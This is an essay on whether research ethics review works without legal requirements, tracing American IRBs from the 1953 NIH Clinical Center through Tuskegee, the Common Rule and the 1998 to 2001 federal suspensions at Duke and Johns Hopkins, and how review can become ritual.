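# Whether ethics review can work without legal requirements, and how required review becomes ritual

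## What ethics review is, and how effective review differs from ritual

In ethics review, a body judges whether a project should go ahead and on what terms. The project is usually research, and the body is usually a research ethics committee, which reviews plans for studies with human participants before they begin. Companies, funders and academic conferences have also set up review bodies, some for research and others for products or business decisions. *Research Ethics Review* reports that scholars have long regarded committee review as necessary but not sufficient for health research, and describes it as a form of social control by a researcher's academic and community peers. Scholars agree much less about whether such review must be required by law.

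### An ordinary case

Jim Ross chaired or co-chaired an American consulting firm's review board for 16 years. His *Research Ethics From the Inside* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) describes how the board handled several large, federally funded telephone surveys about violence between intimate partners. The board had started out as six staff members from different lines of work and one outside ethicist, and nobody at the firm could begin work with participants until it approved the plan. Its members saw that a call could put the respondent at risk if a violent partner overheard the answers. So, straight after the request for consent, the researchers added a question asking whether it was a safe time to talk or the interviewer should call back. Interviewers also reminded respondents that they could end the call at any moment without giving a reason. The board accepted that some risk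 would remain.

Much review is more routine than this and involves no committee meeting. The sociologist Sarah Babb describes one such review, of her own study of review boards, in *Regulating Human Research*. Staff in her university's review office read her application and approved it as exempt from full review, and she based her consent form and script on their templates. A riskier study would eventually have gone to the board's faculty members, but only after she had revised it in consultation with the same staff.

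### IRBs and the Common Rule

In the United States, research ethics committees are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. There are about 2,300 of them, most at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Some are independent businesses that review other organisations' studies for a fee. Elsewhere, governments often manage review more directly. Babb notes that researchers who want to start a clinical trial in France or the United Kingdom typically apply through a national system for review by a committee that the government coordinates.

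American boards work mainly under the Common Rule, the 1991 federal policy on research with human participants, which the government revised in 2018. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, and many boards follow both. The Common Rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires a board to have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are nonscientific, and someone with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions about a project but may not take part in reviewing it.

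The board can approve a project, refuse it, or require changes as a condition of approval. It can also suspend or end a study later if the researchers break the board's terms or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Before approving a project, it must find, among other things, that the plan minimises risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, and that the selection of participants is fair. It must also check the arrangements for informed consent and privacy.

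Much work falls outside the Common Rule, which applies only to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and only if that agency has adopted the rule. A company that experiments on its customers with its own money, in a field that no such agency regulates, therefore does not need a review under the rule. The rule also defines research narrowly, as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, and explicitly excludes journalism, oral history, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and authorised national security operations.

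Other projects count as research but are exempt from most of the requirements if they meet certain conditions. Examples are studies of normal teaching practice, food-tasting studies, brief and harmless behavioural experiments with adults who agree to them, and surveys whose answers are anonymous or could not harm respondents if made public. In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it was considering wider exemptions. Who decides whether a project is exempt can matter as much as the list of exemptions. Ross reports that the consulting firm's board insisted on deciding for itself, after the researchers presented their project, and refused to exempt any study of a vulnerable group.

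### Two claims about freedom from rules

Some critics of required review hold that a body without fixed rules can fit its methods to the work it reviews. A regulation has to settle in advance what reviewers may consider, and it can exclude what matters most. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A genetic study that is safe for every participant can therefore pass even if its findings might later harm their community. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* observes that only the United States forbids its committees to weigh such consequences, and argues for other safeguards during the research rather than more duties for overburdened boards. Ross also encountered problems outside the board's jurisdiction. Staff at the firm reported, for example, a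 client who was intentionally misrepresenting a study's results, and the board typically sent such problems to the firm's leadership or to the client. Ross concluded that organisations may need an additional kind of ethics body. But a board under the federal rules can still adapt to some extent. When the firm ran a health survey abroad in which most respondents could not read, the board and the researchers dropped a long written consent form. Field staff instead read out a short version in plain language, and most respondents marked it with an X.

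The opposing claim is that freedom from rules lets an organisation keep a review body that changes nothing. Management picks the members, decides which projects they see, and can ignore them or dissolve the body when its advice becomes expensive. Critics have the same worry about self-regulation in general, where an industry or organisation sets and enforces its own rules. Ross writes that in a downturn even boards with legal backing can be pushed to free up "the revenue-generating engine". Without that backing, critics expect window dressing, a review body that an organisation keeps mainly to improve its reputation. Writers on technology companies often call this ethics washing. But a legal duty does not rule it out either. Babb finds the phrase "window dressing" in research on the equal-opportunity offices that American employers created in response to civil rights law.

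Ritual review completes its procedures without affecting what anyone does. It is defined by its result, whereas window dressing is defined by its motive, so either can occur without the other. Conscientious reviewers may spend years correcting forms to no effect, and a committee that a company founded for publicity may still stop a bad project. Sociologists have several accounts of how ritual arises, many of which centre on decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal policies from its daily practice.

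### Whether the law requires review, and whether the decision binds

People who argue for or against legal requirements often confuse whether review is required with whether it is binding. Review is required if a law or government regulation obliges the organisation to hold it, and voluntary otherwise. It is binding if a refusal stops the project, whether through law, money, publication or contract, and advisory if the people who receive the conclusions may ignore them. All four combinations exist.

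| | Binding | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | An IRB refuses a federally funded trial, and no university official can approve it. | The US health secretary must consult experts on certain research with children, then makes the decision. |
| **Voluntary** | A firm sends its privately funded studies to its own board and starts none without approval. | A firm's board gives management its opinion on which contracts to pursue. |

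The IRB is the familiar example of review that is both required and binding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, university officials may stop a project the board has approved, but they may not approve one it hasn't. The board's decision also binds people who want to participate. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark (2024) that a competent adult may choose to ride a motorcycle or parachute off a cliff, but may not join a study unless an IRB has allowed the researcher to offer it.

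Review that is required but only advisory is rarer in research ethics. One example is Section 46.407 of the federal regulations, which covers studies with children that a local board cannot approve under the ordinary criteria but that might help with a serious problem in children's health or welfare. Before HHS can fund such a study, the secretary must consult a panel of experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law and allow for public comment, but the panel cannot veto the study.

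Both voluntary examples in the table come from the consulting firm in Ross's essay. The firm first agreed with the government to review its federally funded research with human participants, and later chose to review all such research, whoever funded it. After that, the firm could not contact participants or earn revenue from any of this research without the board's approval, even when the law did not require review.

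The same board could only advise the firm on which contracts to seek. In one case, a court had ordered a study of the health effects of carcinogenic industrial runoff in a community's water supply, to help calculate compensation. The firm's client, a law firm working for the manufacturer, had by Ross's account written specifications designed to understate the harm. The board worked to strengthen the design, and the client cancelled the contract. Ross suspects that the client then found a contractor willing to run the weaker version. The board afterwards advised management not to pursue contracts of this type unless the board had approved the design before the firm submitted a proposal.

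That episode also shows a limit of binding review, which is that a board can bind its own institution but a client can take the project to another contractor. People outside an organisation can also give force to a voluntary review. Ross notes that researchers who cannot show IRB approval now have difficulty renewing their funding, getting partner organisations to cooperate or publishing their results. None of these obstacles depends on a statute covering the study.

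### Activity and effect

Effectiveness here means the difference that review makes to what researchers or companies do and to the people their work affects. A review can be required or binding without being effective. The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), which Fernandez Lynch co-chairs, takes a similar view. AEREO's *Effectiveness vs Efficiency* defines the effectiveness of review boards by outcomes, including the protection of participants, justice in research and public trust. It treats the speed of a board's decisions as a matter of efficiency, since a fast board may protect people well or badly.

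It is far easier to count the forms a review board reads, the days it takes, the meetings it holds and the members it trains than to measure its effect. Sue Coons reported on an article in which Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld listed the usual signs of quality as accreditation, compliance with regulations, expertise and training, satisfied researchers and board members, and quick turnaround. They doubted that these amount to a meaningful assessment of ethical quality. Federal inspectors likewise check whether boards follow the regulations, and GAO found that, as of 2023, the responsible agencies had not assessed how well review protects participants. Protection is hard to measure partly because a prevented injury leaves no evidence. AEREO's *The Problem* gives this difficulty as one reason why researchers have studied the burdens of review much more than its benefits.

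An invented example makes the gap between activity and effect concrete. A committee reads 200 proposals in a year. It refuses none of them and asks for changes in 150. In 140 of those cases the request concerns wording, and for the sake of the example none of the new wording makes any difference to a participant. In the other 10 the committee asks for a safer design, such as a lower dose or an extra check on patients' health. Four of these 10 teams had already spotted the problem and would have fixed it anyway, which leaves six designs that are safer because the committee asked. Meanwhile 12 other teams, knowing that the committee would read their plans, had made their designs safer before they submitted them. The committee found nothing in those designs to query. The effect of review is therefore

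(10 − 4) + 12 = 18 safer designs.

The committee improved 18 of the 200 proposals it reviewed, or 9 per cent, but its records don't show this. They contain 200 proposals, 150 requests for changes and no refusals. From these, an admirer could conclude that the committee improved three-quarters of what it read, and a critic could call it a rubber stamp. Finding the true figure would require knowing what each team would have done without a committee to face, and the teams themselves may not be sure. Even that figure is an incomplete measure of benefit, because one of the improved designs might involve ten volunteers and another ten thousand. A full account would also subtract whatever participants and future patients lost because the 140 arguments over wording delayed useful studies.

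If all 10 teams would have fixed their designs unprompted, and none of the other teams had thought about the committee, the effect would fall from 18 to zero and the committee's work would by definition be a ritual. The files contain neither of these facts, so every entry would stay the same. A refusal rate of zero therefore cannot show whether the review is effective or a ritual.

The Common Rule gives boards reasons to refuse rarely. Boards can require changes, so they have little reason to reject a project that the researchers are willing to fix. For many low-risk studies, a single experienced member may conduct the review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that member may approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. The survey on partner violence would appear in a table of refusals as just another approval, although the review changed how the interviewers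 began their calls. A high refusal rate would not be good evidence of protection either, because a rejected study can go ahead somewhere else, as Ross suspects the runoff study did after the client cancelled the contract.

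## Review committees before the law required them, 1953 to 1974

In 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research arm of the US Public Health Service (PHS), opened a research hospital called the Clinical Center. Its doctors were there to try what ordinary hospitals did not, and the law gave them little guidance. Mark Frankel (1972) reports in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* that before 1950 no federal or state statute dealt specifically with experiments on people. Courts had mostly treated an experiment as bad medical practice. In 1935, however, a Michigan court accepted that medicine needed some experiments, as long as the patient knew and consented and the method stayed close to accepted practice. Judges relied on the profession's standard of acceptable work, so researchers had a legal interest in writing one down.

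### Group review at the Clinical Center

The National Institutes of Health's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board of the Clinical Center* (1953) left each investigator primarily responsible for a study but required a group of colleagues to consider any nonstandard or unusually hazardous procedure before it began. Each NIH institute set up a committee or similar body for this, which could recommend approval or refusal or refer the case to the Medical Board of the Clinical Center, NIH's hospital. The Board had a Clinical Research Committee for such cases. A reviewer of the sociologist Laura Stark's *Behind Closed Doors* describes that committee as the first ethics review board.

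The NIH director appointed every member of the Medical Board. The board had one representative from each institute, the hospital's director (who had no vote), its chief of professional services, and six others chosen from lists that the institutes' representatives and the hospital's director drew up. The rules reserved no seat for a patient, a lawyer or anyone else from outside, though the Clinical Research Committee could call in consultants.

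Reviewers asked whether a procedure was necessary, whether it was medically and ethically proper, and whether the hospital had the staff and facilities to reduce the danger. The investigator was usually in the room. According to Stark, NIH scientists found it unthinkable to judge a study without the person who knew its methods and participants best, and NIH only later came to regard investigators as a contaminating influence on the discussion. Review was voluntary, and the Board's conclusions were advice to the NIH director, who had the final say and could make them binding.

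Every study that used healthy volunteers, most of whom belonged to religious groups and served as an obligation of their faith, went to the Clinical Research Committee. A study of sick patients went there only if an official referred it. James Shannon, who directed NIH from 1955 to 1968, told Frankel that NIH had thought it intrusive for an administrative body to interfere between doctor and patient.

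That exception was a weak point. Shannon noticed that investigators too often called a procedure safe because someone had already used it on patients with a particular disease, when the same procedure in a healthy person would have been carefully reviewed. The 1953 rules did not exempt a procedure from group review because it had been used harmlessly elsewhere, but they relied on investigators to request that review. Patients also had to agree to any departure from accepted practice, but they had to sign a statement only if their physician or the reviewers thought the hazard unusual. Healthy volunteers were therefore the best protected. Doctors also benefited from review, since they could have told a court that their colleagues had examined the work and found it proper.

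### How few institutions followed

Other hospitals and medical schools were free to copy the Clinical Center. In 1960 NIH gave Boston University's Law-Medicine Research Institute a three-year grant to find out what researchers were doing, and in 1962 the institute surveyed 86 departments of medicine. Of the 52 that replied, nine had a document setting out procedures for clinical research, and only two of those documents applied to clinical research in general. Another five departments were writing such a document or favoured having one, and 16 used special consent forms. Frankel, who reports these figures, saw no trend towards guidelines in them. The survey covered only written documents, so it would have missed a department whose doctors just talked over hard cases. Still, it is the best evidence of what American medicine did without outside pressure.

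NIH was meanwhile paying for more and more of this research. Panels of scientists judged the merit of each application but did not have to apply any particular ethical principles. An investigator who won funding could then work for up to seven years under whatever rules the institution had. In the late 1950s NIH considered adopting the Nuremberg Code, the principles from the trial of Nazi doctors, but gave up because officials could not devise one code to fit every kind of experiment.

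Two episodes made this position uncomfortable. In one, a surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal's kidney into a human patient without consulting anyone at the medical school, and Shannon saw no likelihood that the operation would help the patient or yield new knowledge. In the other, two doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn had patients injected with cancer cells in 1963. They told the patients that the procedure was experimental but did not mention cancer. A New York disciplinary committee found both doctors guilty of fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct. The PHS had helped to fund the research, and when a lawsuit followed, the hospital demanded that the PHS take over its defence. The PHS refused, and the case ended in a settlement.

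### The 1966 policy

Shannon's advisers were reluctant to act. A study group under Robert Livingston, an NIH official, reported in November 1964 that any NIH code would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" clinical research. Shannon found this unsatisfactory and looked for a way to make institutions review research without dictating their conclusions. The National Advisory Health Council, which advised the PHS, supported the idea in December 1965. Dael Wolfle, one of its members, told Frankel that national rules would have been either too vague or too specific, so the council preferred to put the burden on experimenters and their colleagues.

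On 8 February 1966 Surgeon General William Stewart, the head of the PHS, made prior review by a committee of the investigator's colleagues at the same institution a condition of PHS grants for clinical research on human beings. The committee had to assess the participants' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining their consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. In July the PHS extended the policy to all its grants for research, training and demonstration projects, as Stewart (1966) explained in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*. Committee members could have no vested interest in the project, and the committee needed more than scientific expertise. The institution had to watch for changes in the project after approval and keep written records of decisions and of consent. It also had to send the PHS an assurance, a signed description of its review procedures.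 From November an institution needed an approved assurance before the PHS would accept its applications for research on people.

No statute required any of this, and an institution that disliked committees could forgo the grant money, but that money was hard to replace. In 1970 NIH provided about 53 per cent of federal support for medical research, and slightly over 30 per cent of its more than 11,000 research grants, or at least 3,300, involved human participants. For anyone who wanted one of those grants, review was compulsory in practice and its outcome was binding. PHS staff could also recommend turning down a project that the local committee had passed. An institution that wanted a committee only for show would still have needed a federal office to approve its procedures.

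The policy left the committees great freedom over substance. Stewart wrote to university administrators that their own judgement would determine what counted as participants' rights, informed consent and risk. Stark argues that the government allowed this mainly because it wanted to move responsibility from NIH to the institutions, to protect itself morally, legally and financially if a participant complained. In 1965 one NIH lawyer had dismissed the previous surgeon general's confidence in researchers with the words "Too much has and can happen." In Frankel's kinder account, Shannon told the advisory council that the major purpose was to help sound clinical research flourish, and that keeping the government out of trouble was a minor one.

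Frankel relied heavily on officials' explanations of their own decisions, and Stark's archival evidence makes the defensive motive hard to dismiss. Local committees could serve both purposes, though the defensive one depends mainly on proof that a review took place.

### Beecher's 22 studies

In June 1966, the Harvard physician Henry Beecher published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that described 22 ethically troubling experiments. Beecher wrote that many of the patients had never had the risks satisfactorily explained to them, and that hundreds more had not known they were in an experiment. The article caused an uproar. It established that such studies happened, but a set of chosen examples could not show how common they were. It also appeared four months after the first policy, so it could not have prompted that policy. Beecher himself had argued in 1959 that most rules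 for human experiments were likely to do more harm than good.

Frankel explicitly left aside the question of whether the new committees did any good. The sociologist Bernard Barber and his group at Barnard College addressed it, first in four conference papers in December 1970 and then in a 1973 book. They found that most medical researchers were strict about balancing risks against benefits, but that a significant minority were more permissive. Review by colleagues could therefore be strict or permissive, depending on which colleagues did it.

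### The Tuskegee study and its 1969 panel

Stewart's policy covered research that the PHS paid others to do, but not studies that the PHS ran itself. One of those studies had been going on since 1932 in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. PHS doctors were observing Black men with syphilis and withholding treatment to learn what the disease did to them. The historian Susan Reverby (2022), in *An Opportunity of This Kind*, counts about 624 men, of whom 427 had syphilis and 197 served as a comparison group. The doctors spoke of "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and never told the men specifically that they had syphilis. They also passed off diagnostic spinal taps as free treatment. In 1947, according to CDC's *Tuskegee timeline*, the PHS set up rapid treatment centres for syphilis, but the men in the study remained untreated.

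The Tuskegee study was no secret within medicine, and the Public Health Service published 13 articles about it. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York health foundation, paid for the men's burials so that their families would permit autopsies. After Beecher's article appeared, one of the fund's boards heard a presentation on unethical research and then discussed two-class medicine, but nobody mentioned Tuskegee.

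Junior staff inside the health service objected. Peter Buxtun, who traced the contacts of people with sexually transmitted diseases in San Francisco, complained repeatedly. Bill Jenkins, one of the first African American epidemiologists the federal health department recruited, set out ethical concerns in a newsletter. By 1969 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had taken over the study, and that year its director, David Sencer, convened a panel to decide whether the study should continue.

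The Milbank Memorial Fund (2022) describes the panel as mainly CDC researchers, with other health professionals and academics, so the agency was judging its own study. One of the outsiders, Clyde Kiser, worked for the foundation that paid for the burials. No one represented the men or their families. In the report he wrote for the fund afterwards, which Reverby found, Kiser discussed some of the study's scientific limits but raised no moral or ethical ones. This is only one participant's record, but it is consistent with the panel's recommendation that the study continue. The fund kept paying for the burials. The CDC then secured the support of the local chapters of the American Medical Association and the National Medical Association, which represents Black physicians. The review had made the study harder to stop, because officials could now answer critics by citing the panel's recommendation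 and the backing of local doctors.

Buxtun eventually told a journalist friend, and the Associated Press made the study widely known in July 1972. The health department appointed a new panel of nine, drawn from law, religion and labour as well as medicine. DocsTeach's *Memorandum Terminating the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* records that Merlin DuVal, the assistant secretary for health, ended the study on the panel's recommendation. Seventy-four of the men with syphilis were still alive. Estimates of deaths directly from the disease range from 28 to more than 100. The panel called the study "ethically unjustified" and concluded that the doctors should have given the men penicillin. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the panel also advised the government in March 1973 to give the survivors all necessary medical care.

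### Whether a legal rule would have stopped it

The CDC held a review in 1969, so a law that merely required one would probably have changed nothing. Both panels gave advice that officials could have ignored, so legal force does not explain the difference between them. The second panel had a wider membership and followed a national scandal, and there is no way to tell which mattered more.

Alabama required a family's permission for an autopsy, although nothing obliged the PHS to obtain a living man's consent to the study. The PHS asked the Milbank fund for $50 per autopsy, for up to ten a year, and assigned a nurse, Eunice Rivers, to get the families to sign. Everyone followed the rule, but following it never led anyone in charge to ask whether the men should have been in the study.

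A more detailed rule might have worked better. If the 1966 policy had covered the PHS's own research, it would have barred reviewers with a vested interest in the project. It would also have required the reviewers to give an opinion on the methods of obtaining consent, and the study had no such methods. The Clinical Center's rules were even more relevant. In 1953 NIH had listed two kinds of hazard that called for group review, and one was the danger to a patient's chance of cure from "withholding or delaying" established treatment. But those rules applied only inside the hospital. They did provide for a small policy committee for the whole PHS, but named only NIH and Clinical Center officials as able to refer problems to it.

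Even so, the reviewers under either set of rules would have been the investigators' colleagues, and in 1969 doctors inside and outside the CDC were content for the study to continue. A committee of such people could have answered the question about consent by writing that consent was unnecessary. The case for a legal rule therefore depends less on requiring review than on specifying who sits on the committee and what they must decide. Congress responded to the scandal with the National Research Act of 1974, which gave the local committees a basis in statute.

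### Britain's committees before 2004

Britain had no statute requiring ethics review for another thirty years. By 1964 its Medical Research Council had declared that research of no direct benefit to the people studied required their true consent. From 1967 research ethics committees spread through British hospitals on guidance from the medical profession and the health service. Britain gave review of drug trials a statutory basis only in 2004, prompted by a 2001 European Union directive on clinical trials that obliged member states to establish ethics committees.

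The directive also required a single ethics opinion per country for each trial, however many hospitals took part. Edward Dove (2019), in *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule*, explains that the British government went further and, as a matter of policy, applied the single opinion to all multi-site research reviewed by National Health Service committees. By the 1990s many people thought the approval process was burdening researchers and harming patients and the economy. Researchers also complained that committees followed different procedures and reached different decisions. The new statute thus came with fewer reviews for each study, though critics of regulation might have expected more.

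Dove's later research found that British committees now work in much the same way. He attributes this kind of consistency to a central structure whose leaders work at it, and to support from the people who use the system. Complaints from one decade and observations from another are not a controlled comparison, so we cannot credit the 2004 law with all of this consistency. American experience also suggests that a statute is not enough to make boards consistent with one another. When Stark observed university boards at work, more than thirty years after the law began to require them, she found that each relied on "local precedents", shorthand rules drawn from its own past cases. Each board's decisions were consistent over time but could differ from those of another university's board working from the same regulations.

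## How federal enforcement turned review into compliance work, 1974 to 2004

American boards could build up their own precedents because Congress had wanted review to be local. *Regulating creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007) reports that legislators placed review inside each institution to leave room for local methods and avoid creating a central bureaucracy. But bureaucracy grew inside the universities after federal officials began checking boards' compliance more closely in 1998.

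### The rules of 1974, 1981 and 1991

On 30 May 1974, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which then oversaw NIH, issued comprehensive regulations on research with human participants. Congress passed the National Research Act that July. White (2020) explains in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* that the Act created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind such research. The commission's 1978 Belmont Report set out three principles. Researchers should respect people's own decisions and protect those less able to make them, avoid harm while making the most of possible benefits, and share the burdens and benefits of research fairly. These principles underlie the Common Rule's criteria for approving a project.

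In 1981 the FDA began to require board review and informed consent for every clinical investigation of the products it regulates, whoever pays for the study. Ten years later 15 federal agencies adopted the Common Rule. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their review board, says this was the first time federally funded research followed one ethical standard across agencies.

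These regulations are more exact about procedure than about judgement. A board must decide whether risks are "reasonable", though there is no scale for measuring this. But its minutes must record who attended, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, why the board required any change, and how it resolved disputes.

Few boards followed all of these rules. Babb calls the years up to the late 1990s an "era of approximate compliance". A professor, usually unpaid, ran the board with the help of one clerk. Members took their ethical duties seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. At a conference in 1980, two researchers from Tufts University said it was the chair's job to learn the current rules and teach them to everyone else.

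### Deaths and suspensions, 1996 to 2001

In March 1996 Nicole Wan, a 19-year-old nursing student at the University of Rochester, volunteered for a study of airborne chemicals and lung cancer led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Doctors numbed her throat with lidocaine, passed a flexible tube into her lungs and brushed off some cells. According to MIT News' *Student dies at Rochester in MIT-based study*, they kept her under observation for about 90 minutes and let her go home. Half an hour later she had trouble breathing, and she died two days after the procedure. The university's inquiry found that she had apparently received a lethal dose of lidocaine. A committee can require a maximum dose when it reviews a study plan, but it cannot monitor how much the doctor actually gives.

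In June 1998 the health department's Inspector General criticised the whole system, warning that "the effectiveness of IRBs is in jeopardy". The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) summarises the complaint as volunteers with scant resources trying to oversee far more research than anyone had planned for in the 1970s. The Inspector General wanted more accountable boards, better training, more flexible federal requirements and better indicators of how well boards did their job. In April 2000 the same office found that enforcement had increased but there had been little progress on the rest.

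Enforcement had increased from almost nothing. The Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), the small federal office that enforced the health department's rules, investigated only one institution on site between April 1997 and May 1998. Between June 1998 and March 2000 it investigated ten, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Subjects*, and it suspended federally funded research at seven. The FDA's routine inspections of boards rose from 213 in the 1997 fiscal year to 336 in 1999. The Inspector General described a "sentinel effect", in which each suspension at a famous medical centre led the others to examine their own boards.

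Duke University Medical Center was the first major academic institution to have its research halted. When OPRR's staff visited in December 1998, they found meetings without a quorum, inconsistent records and a number of voters that varied between projects. Duke could not show how its board had followed the special rules for research with children. Duke's director and assistant director of grants and contracts sat on the board, so people whose job was to bring in research money were voting on the research. OPRR also found that the board did not conduct "substantive and meaningful" reviews of projects already under way.

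Duke sent two plans for improvement, and OPRR found both inadequate. On 10 May 1999 it barred the centre from enrolling anyone in research, which stopped about 2,000 studies, as the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) reported. A 12-member task force wrote a better plan, and OPRR lifted the ban four days later. Duke promised a second board, training, more community members and a fresh review of projects that the board had approved at several doubtful meetings. None of the findings concerned an injured participant. The ban, however, forced a cardiologist, James Jollis, to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental treatment.

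Jesse Gelsinger died that September in a University of Pennsylvania trial that tested the safety of a gene therapy. His death drew wide attention to the boards, but the crackdown had already begun. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports the FDA's findings that the trial's sponsors had not adequately documented some patients' consent and had waited until nearly a year after a similar study ended to report that two monkeys had died in it. That lapse in paperwork also kept a possible warning from the regulator. According to the magazine Distillations, the researchers had also promised the FDA stricter criteria for admitting patients but never applied them.

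The largest suspension followed another death in 2001, when Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling hexamethonium in a Johns Hopkins study of how the airways relax. By then the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had replaced OPRR. In a letter of 19 July, OHRP (2001) found that neither the investigators nor the board had obtained published evidence linking the chemical to lung damage, which a routine database search would have found. The supplier had labelled it for laboratory use only, but the consent form called it a "medication". The first participant to inhale it had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers gave it to others before those symptoms had cleared and before telling the board about them.

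OHRP's inspectors then examined the rest of Hopkins's review system. The medical school's boards had not yet produced minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. Worse, members had not heard presentations of most new projects or discussed them at any meeting. OHRP suspended nearly all federally supported human research at Hopkins, and PBS's *Research Halt* reported that $300 million in funding was at stake. The FDA (2001) did its own inspection and listed inadequate minutes first among the problems it found.

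The dean, Edward Miller, called many of OHRP's complaints "bureaucratic" and gave the slow typing of minutes as an example, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. The word was fair for the slow typing, but hardly for the failure to discuss projects at a meeting. OHRP reinstated Hopkins three days after the suspension, once the university proposed another board and training for all members and staff.

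### What inspectors cited

The Institute for Progress argues that federal inspections in these years dealt largely with small departures from procedure rather than substantive ethical failings. The best evidence comes from *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters* (Weil, Rooney and colleagues, 2010), written by a team that included OHRP officials. The paper counts the faults that the office and its predecessor cited in letters to institutions over two periods.

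| Subject of the citation | October 1998 to June 2002 (1,120 citations) | August 2002 to August 2007 (762 citations) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent forms and the consent process | 27% | 34% |
| A board's first review of a project | 25% | 20% |
| Review of projects under way | 10% | 5% |
| Written policies and procedures | 8% | 15% |

Poor records, including minutes, made up only 4 per cent of the citations in the later period. Many of the consent citations were about substance, since the most common faults were forms that failed to describe the study or its risks properly. Among citations about the first review of a project, the share concerning the criteria for approval, such as minimising risk and choosing participants fairly, rose from about one-third in the earlier period to almost two-thirds in the later one.

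These figures make it hard to argue that inspectors cared only about minutes, but they don't fully refute the critics. A citation for not applying a criterion may mean that members never considered the risk, or that they did and nobody wrote it down. Most of the letters also followed a complaint or some other sign of trouble, so they are a poor guide to ordinary boards. Weil and colleagues thought citations might have fallen because institutions had improved, but they had no data to show it, and OHRP had opened only half as many investigations prompted by complaints or other signs of trouble.

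### From volunteers to compliance staff

According to Babb's history of the boards, OHRP could punish institutions but could not issue formal precedents, so administrators knew the penalties better than they knew what the rules required. Universities therefore adopted the most conservative reading of the rules, in what Babb calls an "era of hypercompliance", and hired people who could master the details. In a 2007 survey, more than half of the respondents worked in offices with at least three full-time staff. Another survey that year found that the median annual cost of a board at an academic medical centre was $781,224, with salaries the largest item.

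The new staff took over routine decisions like those on Babb's own study, and some joined the board as voting members and approved lower-risk projects themselves. From about the mid-2000s, when the resulting delays began to obstruct medical research, the offices turned to standard forms and routines to speed up review. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Babb argues that trained full-time officials are better than busy professors at applying complicated rules thousands of times.

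Such an arrangement could weaken review, as an example with two imaginary boards considering the same risky drug trial shows. Members of the first board argue about the dose for an hour, get the researchers to lower it, and lose their notes. Members of the second approve the trial in two minutes, and a clerk records a quorum, a vote of nine to none with one abstention, and a sentence finding the risks reasonable. An inspector who arrives a year later can read the second board's file but can't hear the first board's argument, so the first board is penalized. A dean who has just watched Duke lose 2,000 studies will pay someone to make sure that no file has gaps, and that person will ask members and researchers for whatever is missing. Because their time is limited, they then spend more of it on the file and less on the dose.

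The suspensions support some parts of this argument better than others. Universities certainly hired more staff, and Duke Health had to answer, among other points, the need for a full-time administrator after the 1999 ban. But universities were not acting only out of fear, because regulators also told them to expand their review operations. OHRP wrote to Hopkins that its volume of research called for more boards and more professional and clerical staff.

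Inspectors can sometimes check a board's judgement by reading documents. After the suspension, Hopkins sent OHRP minutes based on verbatim transcripts, and in October 2001 OHRP replied with a long list of concerns about the discussions themselves. At the medical school, the chair often dominated. One board approved cancer trials without a cancer specialist present, although the chair remarked, "I wish we had an oncologist here." A member who thought a consent form was inaccurate said it was "not worth holding up the study to fix it". The boards were by then using a checklist of everything a consent form must contain, but they still passed forms with serious gaps, which is a clear example of ritual review.

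In the same letter, OHRP told Hopkins that it might consider alternatives to verbatim transcripts, and that recording a vote as "unanimous" was not enough. A short summary with a full count of votes would have met the regulation and concealed nearly everything that had worried the inspectors.

The least certain claim is that attention shifted away from the ethical questions. Staff who handle the regulations might equally free board members to think about risk. Babb drew on interviews with more than 50 people, mostly current or former board administrators. Such interviews can establish that decisions moved to staff, but not whether participants became less safe. The volunteer board members had not always deliberated much before, either. Before the suspension, boards at Hopkins approved most projects without any discussion, so for those projects paperwork had no discussion to displace. In October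 OHRP praised the quality of the reviews done since July by the hospital board that had approved Roche's study.

Michael Carome had defended the Duke suspension for OPRR and co-signed the Hopkins suspension for OHRP. Later, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, he complained in *Outrage of the Month* that federal enforcement had plummeted (Carome, 2017). Compliance offices nevertheless kept the staff they had hired.

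### Five explanations of ritual

Long before the suspensions, sociologists had offered different explanations of how procedures lose their purpose. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, Robert Merton attributed the problem to officials' own habits. Organisations train and reward people for following rules until following them becomes the aim, and officials sincerely forget what the rules were for. Merton called this ritualism. If he was right, full-time staff should become more rigid as they gain experience, so experienced staff who press for flexibility are evidence against him. Babb describes such staff in a movement among research administrators that promoted more flexible treatment of social research after the years of hypercompliance.

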